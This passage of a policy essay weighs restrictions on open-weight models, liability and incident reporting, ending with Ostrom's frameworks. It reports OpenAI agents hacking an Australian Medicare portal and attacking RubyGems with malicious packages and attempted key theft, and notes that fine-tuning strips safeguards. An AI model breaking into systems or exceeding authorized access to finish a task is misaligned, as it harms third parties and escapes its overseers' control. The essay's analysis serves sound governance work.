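Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's safeguards quickly and cheaply by fine-tuning it. Gomes points out that closed models can share this weakness, because some developers let customers fine-tune hosted models. This is a good reason not to assume closed models are safe, although their developers can still monitor how customers use them.

Many users want a model that its developer cannot control. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and the developer can't later change or retire the version the hospital relies on. Open models are often cheaper too. One of AISI's long simulated cyberattacks cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Defenders sometimes need open models. According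 to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), when Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of the July attack on its systems, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open ones.

### Five kinds of restriction

The strictest option is a ban on publishing any model above a stated capability level. Regulators would have to define that level, and the available proxies are poor. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed a related rule that would require companies to have a licence to export the weights of certain models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need a licence if its training took at least 10^26 operations, if it had at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranked in the global top ten on a recognised measure. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the compute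 threshold by 20 October, and only four had reached the size threshold. The ranking condition is much broader because a high place on one narrow measure could be enough. None of these conditions shows whether a model can do anything dangerous.

A government could instead require testing before release. This matters more for an open model than a hosted one because the developer can't correct mistakes afterwards. The test also has to be stricter. A hosted model may be acceptable because filters block dangerous requests, but evaluators should test an open model as if its users had already removed the safeguards. A developer can prepare for such a test by weakening the model's dangerous abilities, for example by filtering its training data. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4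 model before releasing it in November.

With delayed release, the developer offers the model as a hosted service first and publishes the weights later. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Eleven days is a short time to find and fix serious problems. Z.ai conducted security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights. A delay also lets the developer cancel publication if the hosted version turns out to be dangerous.

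A law could require a hosting platform such as Hugging Face to remove particular models, check the identity of people who download them, or demand safety information from uploaders. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models in 2025, so it couldn't examine each one closely, but it could start with the few hundred most downloaded.

Cloud companies also run open models for customers. They can record requests and refuse some of them, which restores part of the control that the developer gave up. This works best for the largest models. Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, so its weights would take up at least a terabyte even if compressed to four bits per parameter. That is more than the memory of 12 Nvidia H100 chips, so most people who want to use the full model will need a host. Smaller models can run on a laptop, and a duty on hosts has no effect on users who have downloaded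 the model and run it themselves.

Finally, a government can ban the use of particular foreign models. This mainly affects businesses that obey the law. It could keep a bank from relying on software with a hidden flaw, or reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers. But a criminal abroad can still download the same model, so the ban does little to stop misuse.

### How much time does a unilateral ban buy?

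Suppose the United States bans its developers from publishing the weights of models above a certain capability level. The ban works until a developer it doesn't cover publishes an equivalent model. Suppose that happens *u* months after the first closed model at that level, and that without the ban an American company would have published an equivalent *a* months after that closed model. The ban then delays the open release of such a model by *u* − *a* months, or not at all if *a* is at least as large as *u*.

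The latest measurements suggest that *u* is usually a few months. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, on its general index of capabilities, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives less weight to the second result because it has fewer such simulations, and they lack the active defenders of a real network.

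The table shows what these gaps imply for a ban that covers only American developers.

| When an American company would have published | Months bought if others trail by 4 | Months bought if others trail by 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Together with the first closed model | 4 | 7 |
| 2 months later | 2 | 5 |
| 4 months later | 0 | 3 |
| 7 months later or more | 0 | 0 |

A ban would therefore typically delay the open release of a capability by at most the open–closed gap, and by that much only if an American company would otherwise publish a frontier model immediately. American companies have mostly kept their best models closed. The leading open models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which already determine when a given capability becomes openly available. An American ban on publication would not bind any of these companies.

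OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, on 5 August 2025. Ten weeks earlier, DeepSeek had published a version of R1 that scores 142.2, and in late July Alibaba had published a Qwen model that scores 145.8. On this measure, a ban on publishing gpt-oss-120b would not have delayed access to open-weight models this capable. A general index doesn't show differences between particular uses, so a ban might have caused some delay for a use in which OpenAI's model was stronger.

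A later ban on open weights would restrict more if American companies began to publish models closer to the frontier. thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* quotes the commentator Andrew Curran, who wrote in July that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had met several developers to discuss how American open models could match Chinese ones.

An average gap can also mislead when capabilities improve in jumps. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has recorded, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that the gaps it had measured earlier don't predict how soon open models will catch up. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder reports that it was the best open model they had seen at offensive hacking but remained far behind the leading American models. No company proposed to publish Mythos Preview's weights,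 but if one had tried to in April, a ban would have delayed open access to similar hacking ability by at least the three months until Kimi K3 appeared, and probably by much longer.

The gap also depends on how people measure it. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponded to about eight points on its index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Both figures can be right because the lag in months runs from when a closed model first reached the open model's level, while the lag in points compares the open model with the newest closed one. The National Law Review reports that CAISI put DeepSeek's V4-Pro eight months behind the frontier in May, though AISI found a gap of only five months on its short hacking tasks. Four to eight months is probably a fair range for recent models, depending on the task.

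The same arithmetic is a reason to prefer a delay to a permanent ban. If developers the restriction doesn't cover publish an equivalent model after five months, a six-month delay protects the public from misuse for as long as a ban would. After that, a ban would keep hindering researchers and businesses without delaying misuse any further.

A restriction could gain additional time if it slowed the developers it doesn't cover, which would happen if they learned mainly from American open models. However, American companies mainly complain that Chinese developers distil the companies' hosted models, which a ban on publishing weights doesn't prevent. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes measures that Anthropic introduced in October to make this distillation harder. If these measures work, the gap between open and closed models may widen without any rule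 on open weights.

### Do restrictions push users out of sight?

Gomes argues that restrictions may displace risks instead of reducing them. Most countries can't train or host frontier models, so open weights are one of their main ways to get advanced AI. If governments restrict open weights without providing a supervised alternative, people will turn to unauthorised tools, offshore providers and private hardware. Regulators will then see less of what people do, and the danger may not fall by much.

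The claim about computing power is well supported. A study that Gomes cites found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, 30 of which offered the graphics processors used for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's large AI computing clusters, and China has about 15 percent. Open models clearly give other countries more choices, although the largest still need expensive hardware to run.

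There is less direct evidence that people evade restrictions on models. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by Gartner, a research firm, in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees used prohibited public AI tools. This shows that some employees break workplace bans, but most such tools are hosted services, and leaders' suspicions don't establish how many employees used them. The chip-smuggling case he also cites shows that buyers evade controls on scarce hardware. Copying weights is much easier than smuggling chips, so evasion might be more common for models, but the case doesn't show whether it is.

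Gomes's figures on the growth of Hugging Face and of tools for running models at home are even weaker evidence. That growth happened while people could freely download open models, so restrictions on weights can't have caused it. It also shows that much open-model use is already hidden from regulators, since a person who downloads a model and runs it privately is no more visible to them before a ban than after one.

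Displacement is a more serious concern for companies that use open models through a supervised host. Suppose 1,000 companies use a Chinese model on American cloud services, and a ban leads 900 to switch to hosted American models and 100 to move to overseas providers. Regulators could no longer monitor those 100. The effect on public safety depends on what those companies do, and the ones most determined to misuse a model are probably the least likely to obey the ban.

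Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, made a similar point about Chinese models. He warned that scaring large American cloud companies away from hosting them would drive start-ups to "sketchier providers", according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. His prediction is reasonable, but nobody seems to have measured how users of an open model behaved after a government restricted it.

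The final step, from lower visibility to greater danger, is conjecture. A restriction might push a few users into hiding but also stop many others from causing harm. Gomes writes only that restrictions "may" displace risks, and he limits the argument to restrictions without governed alternatives. He prefers openness combined with controls on the chips that run the models and with institutional and liability rules. But most of the hardware controls don't exist yet, so governments can't offer them as an alternative today.

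### The case against publishing some capabilities

Supporters of restriction can accept most of this and still object to publishing certain models. According to Axios, Dario Amodei argues that increasingly capable open models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights. If a model turns out to be better at designing pathogens than its developer thought, the developer can shut it down the same day if it is hosted, but can't recall the weights if they have been published.

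Thezvi concludes from this that a law cannot both let anyone publish any open model, whatever the government decides, and prevent catastrophic misuse. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would require companies to be able to shut down powerful hosted models. Nobody can build such a switch for weights that other people possess, and thezvi notes that the bill effectively exempts open models. In his view, the models that are hardest to stop would therefore face the fewest requirements.

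People already misuse open models. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. The attackers might have managed with other tools, so this doesn't show how much harm the model added. Kimi K3 helped AISI and CAISI with offensive hacking despite its safeguards.

Even a short delay may be valuable if defenders use it well. If they could find and fix, as an illustrative rate, 20 percent of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, 41 percent of the original systems would still be vulnerable after four months and 21 percent after seven. This example shows why AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders need access to the best closed models during this period, which Anthropic intended to provide when it gave selected organisations Mythos Preview.

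Defenders get this preparation time even without a ban, as long as the strongest developers keep their weights private. A ban on American publication adds only the extra months in the calculation above. Delay may also help less in biology, where people cannot install a patch. Governments could help by using the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA or develop vaccines, but both can take longer than the current gap.

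If a capability should never become public, one country's rule isn't enough. If five developers each had an independent 20 percent chance of publishing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would publish is 67 percent. Stopping one developer reduces that to 59 percent, while stopping four reduces it to 20 percent. Most of the benefit comes from covering nearly everyone, including developers in countries that may not trust each other.

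There are some signs of restraint outside the United States. In late 2026 Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Tencent had done with Hy4. If this continues, dangerous capabilities may take longer to appear in open models, and an American restriction would provide more time than past gaps suggest. The companies may have had other motives, though, since keeping a model closed makes it easier to charge for, and they knew their government was preparing export rules.

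### The 2026 dispute over Chinese open models

The American argument became urgent in July, when Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard. In June, an interagency panel had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

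On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and 21 other organisations published an open letter in support of open models. Google and OpenAI soon joined, and more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. Anthropic did not sign. The letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), does not mention China. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reads it as an attempt to discourage the US government from banning or limiting open models.

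The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that outside researchers can find flaws in open models, and that reliance on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and ask policymakers to address unlawful copying separately. These are serious arguments, and CrowdStrike was an original signatory, which suggests that some defenders do value open models. But the letter gives no capability level at which its signatories would stop supporting publication.

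Most of the signatories have something to gain. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, and Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. Other backers want to weaken OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

Those two companies have the opposite interest because cheap Chinese models put pressure on their prices. The Decoder relays a New York Times report that both were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. OpenAI could consistently support American open models and oppose Chinese ones, but then the letter's case for competition would apply only to some competitors. None of this shows that either side is wrong about the risks.

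According to the same report, the White House preferred to ban particular Chinese models on national security grounds. Other options included a sanctions list, official warnings, and an executive order making American hosts of Chinese models responsible for security and liable for failures. The Commerce Department had drafted rules in the summer of 2025, but advisers who favoured lighter regulation blocked them.

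A selective ban would be easier to justify if the government had found a hidden flaw in a particular model. It would be a poor response to a capability that several Chinese models share, since users could switch to another one. Officials would also have to decide whether a ban on one model covers its fine-tuned versions. This would be a large task because Qwen is the base for roughly 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to The National Law Review.

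The administration was still considering a ban in late August, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026). By mid-October it had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation, and Zhou describes a narrower approach that relied on technical defences, limits on government purchasing and support for American open models.

In November officials were discussing a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, which carries a Reuters report, gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Qwen. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers. Disclosure might embarrass such companies into switching, but it would not affect a hacker. At that point the government had not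 restricted or punished the Chinese developers.

China's government may end up limiting Chinese open models more than the US government does. The October draft would ban the export of some AI hacking tools and require licences for the most advanced models. Since 16 October, companies have also had to register exports of the listed technologies, although Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the scope of this duty is unsettled. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) says that foreign customers could still use Chinese models as hosted services.

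The draft may restrict publication less than it appears to. It excludes technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish new models before the final rules arrive. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Chinese law firm, says the ministry has proposed automatic licences for open-source releases. If nearly every applicant gets one, the government will learn who is publishing what but block few releases. The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December.

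## Can deployment rules and liability do the work instead?

If restricting models gains only a few months, governments could concentrate on the places where harm occurs, such as a hospital that relies on a faulty model or a power company that hackers attack. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call their strategy resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does.

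Many of their proposals are uncontroversial, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for software companies that use AI to find flaws in their own software. They also favour open models and several competing regulators, but concede that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes licensing, bans on open weights and export controls. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. Nonproliferation also creates single points of failure. If a few companies supply the model behind every application, one flaw affects every application, and a society that relied on keeping weights secret has little protection once they leak. A biological attack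 still requires materials and equipment, so restricting access to these helps whether the attacker learned from an AI system or a textbook.

Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), draws on the history of computer security. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Governments didn't restrict these tools, and defenders came to rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also admit that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today.

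### Preparing before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes policies that target whichever models are currently the most advanced from those that target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. Chip controls can limit who builds the largest computing clusters, but they can't permanently keep a dangerous capability from people with ordinary hardware, because any given capability gets cheaper to reproduce over time. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

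Toner calls the time between a clear forecast of a capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She supports delaying open releases to lengthen it, and wants better forecasts so defenders can start earlier. Suppose hospitals need 18 months to replace vulnerable software, and open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. The hospitals would need a warning 10 to 14 months before the first closed model with the relevant hacking ability appeared.

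In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued for reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. They meant this to complement controls on development, which they thought would become less feasible as the number of developers grew.

### What if the harm is fast or irreversible?

Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, because society has experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than their makers. Resilience depends partly on recovering from damage and learning from it, and a severe enough pandemic might leave little chance to do either.

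The 2026 essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that AI produces dangers even its developers don't anticipate, which could justify keeping products off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the power to do this restricts companies because of harms that haven't happened, and that such powers tend to grow. They cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption, which it abandoned after court rulings and executive action. Encryption then made online banking possible. This shows that a government can overestimate a danger, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the dangers of AI are also overestimated.

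In their first essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, arguing that a system that pursued goals in unacceptable ways would fail in low-stakes settings before anyone trusted it with important decisions. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it tried to steal them, they write, the attempt would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign".

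Something similar happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website. The stakes were indeed low, and little harm followed. But nobody had authorized the agent's access, and OpenAI didn't notice for almost two months. The argument holds only if developers catch such failures much faster.

People can support resilience without thinking AI is an ordinary technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the first essay, rejects its premise but suggests its policy conclusions may be right, because it is especially important not to slow down defenders when a technology is unusually powerful.

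Resilience is hard to put into practice because it needs legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of organisations to improve their defences. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the US government is bad at this, and that restrictions look tempting partly because the executive branch can impose them alone. A fair comparison would judge both restrictions and resilience as governments would actually carry them out, and governments have a poor record on both.

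### Knowing the context without controlling the model

The developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every way people will use it. A hospital that deploys the model knows which patients it affects, which staff check its answers and what happens if an answer is wrong. The hospital can limit the model to drafting appointment letters, or require a doctor to approve anything about treatment.

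Rules for deployers can still be hard to write. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against labelling a whole field such as insurance "high-risk", because this treats software that reads scanned forms the same as software that makes decisions about people. In 2024, Colorado legislators passed an act that would require developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination, then postponed it until at least June 2026. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible.

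A deployer also often can't inspect or repair the model. A hospital using a hosted model has neither its weights nor its training data. It can test the model with sample questions, but the developer may change the model afterwards. Even when the weights are open, nobody can find most faults by reading them, and fine-tuning to correct one fault may introduce another. The hospital can filter answers, add human checks or stop using the model. Thousands of deployers may each have to work around a fault in the model that the developer could fix once.

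### Who pays for a $10 million loss?

Liability could give each company a reason to prevent the harms it can prevent most cheaply. In a typical negligence case, the injured person has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused the harm. Under strict liability, they don't have to prove that the defendant was careless, but they still have to prove causation.

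Suppose a developer sells access to a general-purpose model, a second company fine-tunes it to answer questions about medicines, and a pharmacy chain puts the resulting model on its website. The model recommends wrong doses, and customers suffer losses of $10 million.

The pharmacy has the clearest duty to the customers because it serves them directly. The developer has never dealt with them and may have prohibited medical use, so a court would probably ask whether the developer should have foreseen the harm. On causation, the fine-tuner may argue that the original model gave the same bad advice, while the developer may argue that fine-tuning removed a warning. To settle this, the customers need access to both versions of the model and to the companies' records. Even that may not be enough, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

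The court must then apportion the loss. Under several liability, each company pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the customers can collect the full loss from any one responsible company, which can then seek contributions from the others.

If this loss has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, the expected annual loss is $1 million. Any one of the three companies could prevent it entirely. Retraining would cost the developer $600,000, better testing would cost the fine-tuner $200,000, and having pharmacists check the answers would cost the pharmacy $350,000. The table shows each company's expected liability if nobody takes precautions. These figures are invented for illustration.

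| Rule | Developer | Fine-tuner | Pharmacy | Who takes precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | $0 | $0 | $0 | Nobody |
| Pharmacy pays everything | $0 | $0 | $1 million | Pharmacy, for $350,000 |
| Equal shares | $333,000 | $333,000 | $333,000 | Fine-tuner, for $200,000 |
| Shares of 70, 10 and 20 percent, based on revenue | $700,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | Developer, for $600,000 |
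| Cheapest avoider pays everything | $0 | $1 million | $0 | Fine-tuner, for $200,000 |

All the rules except the first prevent the loss, but making the richest company pay the most triples the cost of preventing it. The last rule gives the best result if the court can identify which company could prevent the loss at the lowest cost. That is difficult because each company knows its own costs best and has a reason to exaggerate them.

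Contracts can correct a bad liability rule. If the pharmacy is liable for everything, it could save $100,000 by paying the fine-tuner $250,000 to do the testing, provided it can check that the fine-tuner did the work. But a developer with a strong market position can use contracts to pass liability to customers who can't repair the model.

The result changes again if the fine-tuner is worth only $1 million. Its expected loss can't exceed $100,000, so it has too little reason to spend $200,000 even under the cheapest-avoider rule. With equal several shares, nobody takes precautions, and harmed customers recover only about $7.7 million. With joint and several liability, the developer and the pharmacy might split the shortfall and pay $4.5 million each. The pharmacy's expected liability would rise to $450,000, enough to make it pay for the checks.

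### Damages for a disaster that didn't happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks liability could also reduce catastrophic risk. A regulator has to know in advance which precautions developers should take, whereas liability leaves that decision to the developers, who know more about their systems. He favours strict liability for the most dangerous AI activities and compulsory insurance, which would help when a company is too small to pay for the harm it causes.

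A large enough catastrophe would exceed any insurance policy and might leave no court to award damages. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages in smaller cases where a similar failure could have caused a disaster. Suppose a court found that a minor breach by an AI agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The court could add $10 million to the award, however little the breach cost, and the developer would pay while it was still able to.

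The size of the award depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If that probability were one in a million, the additional damages would be only $100,000. Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on such estimates, which they consider personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They also think uncertainty about causation limits what liability can do, and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful development.

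The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are sceptical because of what happened in cybersecurity. Insurers were supposed to make their customers safer, but they have struggled to find out which precautions work. Fear of lawsuits also leads companies to keep the results of breach investigations confidential. AI insurers would probably have even less evidence to work with, since there are fewer past losses to study and the models keep changing.

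### The Medicare breach

Courts, insurers and regulators can act on an incident only if somebody tells them about it. Incident reporting lets the parties involved share information when, as often happens, the developer has the records of what its model did, another organisation owns the damaged system, and a government agency is best placed to warn others.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct how an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending in an internal test. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

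| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (a cyber intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline |
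| 17 September | The agency briefs the responsible minister's advisers |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for the first 54 days. It then spent 29 days checking the facts before it told anyone in Australia, and the remaining nine days passed inside the Australian government. A 72-hour deadline that began when OpenAI found the breach would have required a report by 15 August at the latest, but it would not have shortened the first 54 days.

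Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to tell those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He now thinks it should have told them sooner, even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

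It was unclear whom OpenAI and Services Australia should each have told about the breach. The agency treated it as an ordinary security flaw with "low" impact and had not contacted the AI Safety Institute when the minister's office asked about it. Its head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The "low" rating was reasonable as a measure of the damage done, but it didn't capture the more worrying fact that an AI agent had hacked a government website to complete a research task.

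Politicians also didn't know at first whether anyone had broken the law. The deputy prime minister said the breach raised questions about this, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* later reported that the agent had broken no current law, and that police hadn't investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime.

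In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. The recommendation on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", although The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) made mandatory reporting sound settled. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

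Any duty to report incidents has to overcome a company's reasons for staying silent. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $1 million in legal claims and lost business, and there is a 5 percent chance that someone else would discover it. The penalty for concealment would have to exceed $20 million before reporting became cheaper. The government can instead lower the cost of reporting. HeadTopics says Australia is expected to give companies some protection from penalties if they report in time. OpenAI says it would welcome mandatory reporting.

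### RubyGems, where the victim knew first

RubyGems is a public registry from which programmers download packages of Ruby code. On 12 May 2026 its security team announced that somebody was flooding it with malicious packages. A board member of Ruby Central, an organisation behind the registry, described a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign", according to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026). RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 packages, as Dünya's *OpenAI ajanları sınırı aştı 500’den fazla zararlı paket kaldırıldı* reports.

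The source became public only four months later, when the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, attributed the packages to OpenAI agents. Many of the packages had "oai" in their names or author fields, and they resembled the work of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed were its own. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. The information came from British local government websites. RubyGems said its own data couldn't prove that AI agents had made the packages.

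The agents made the servers of RubyDoc.info, a documentation service, run their code, and tried to steal the keys that RubyGems users need to publish packages, through a flaw that was new at the time. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* reports that RubyGems found no evidence the attempted theft had succeeded, but the researchers couldn't rule it out. A prompt notice from OpenAI might have helped RubyGems find the flaw sooner and warn users. A report to a regulator alone would have helped only if the regulator passed it on.

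The researchers understood from people in the Ruby community that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible for the attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, suggested that either OpenAI couldn't find the attack in its records, or it knew and chose not to tell anyone. A duty to report would address only deliberate silence, so if OpenAI couldn't find the attack, the rules would also have needed to require it to keep usable records and search them.

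By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents and was spending more than $500,000 a day on about 7,000 processors to search some 50 petabytes of data. A smaller developer might not be able to afford such a search, which is a reason to require monitoring while agents run instead of a search months later.

### Harm before release

Neither incident involved a product. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user of the Medicare agent, and it said it was investigating the RubyGems incident as part of a review of agents in training and evaluation. The July intrusion at Hugging Face did not involve a product either. A rule for hospitals or hiring tools would not have bound anyone involved, and a duty that began at release would not yet have applied. An article in Lawfare makes the broader objection that some of the most serious future risks may come from models that companies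 use internally.

Liability can apply in these cases, which are simpler in one respect because no fine-tuner or outside deployer shares the blame. But the organisations harmed had no contract with OpenAI and may not have known whom to sue. Their losses were also fairly small, so ordinary damages would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size.

Stronger defences would also have helped. The Medicare portal was an ageing system, and the minister has asked for its data to move to a better-protected website. Kwon suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their sites. This is sensible advice because criminals can use agents too, but following it would make potential victims pay to guard against mistakes in a developer's tests.

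Some of Australia's proposals would bind the developer earlier. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing the Guardian, lists a duty to maintain safety controls at every stage of development and deployment. The government will also consider a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable measures to prevent harm that their models then cause. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that the company intended the harm, but they would have to establish which measures were reasonable for an unreleased model that few people outside the company had examined.

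## What do diagnostic frameworks for institutions ask?

Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on resilience, Sanders and Casar on a pause followed by licensing, and Weil on liability. They disagree partly about how dangerous AI is and partly about what kind of problem it poses. Scholars of institutions have studied the second question in other fields for decades. Their diagnostic frameworks list questions to answer about a problem before choosing an institution to govern it.

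### Ostrom's case against panaceas

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people manage fisheries, forests and irrigation water. These are common-pool resources: it is hard to keep people out, and whatever one person takes is no longer there for others. Policymakers often prescribed either government control or private ownership for all of them. In *Going beyond panaceas*, Ostrom, Janssen and Anderies (2007) call any single blueprint that people apply to every environmental problem a "panacea". That includes community ownership, although Ostrom was best known for showing that it can succeed.

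Ostrom (2007), in *A diagnostic approach for going beyond panaceas*, proposed looking first at four things: the resource system (such as a fishery), the units people take from it (the fish), the users and the governance system. She divided these, along with the wider setting and the results, into 51 more specific variables, such as how far the units move and who monitors the users. The analyst starts with a clear question and adds the variables that could change the answer, so there is no need to measure all 51.

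The framework is meant to help answer three broad questions:

1. What will people probably do under a particular set of rules in a particular setting, and with what results?
2. How would the rules and the use of the resource develop by themselves, and how would outside money or pressure change that?
3. How well would the arrangement survive a shock?

The second question is easy to neglect in AI policy, but the effect of a ban on open weights, for example, depends on the answer.

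Ostrom also used the framework to show how much the ecologist Garrett Hardin had assumed in his 1968 essay on the "tragedy of the commons". Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it. His argument requires many herders who decide separately and care only about short-term gain, no rules, animals that each herder owns and can sell, and a pasture small enough to overgraze.

People do overuse a resource under those conditions. In experiments that Ostrom ran with Roy Gardner and James Walker, eight people divided tokens between a private investment and a shared resource. The group would have earned the most by putting 36 tokens into the shared resource. Game theory predicted 64, and the participants put in even more. But when they could talk face to face between rounds, they came close to the best level, although nothing bound them to keep their promises.

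This result qualifies the simple pausing game, in which talking cannot help. People often cooperate better than such models predict. But rival companies with shareholders may not behave like laboratory volunteers, and a developer can't easily see whether a competitor has kept its word.

### Two fisheries on one coast

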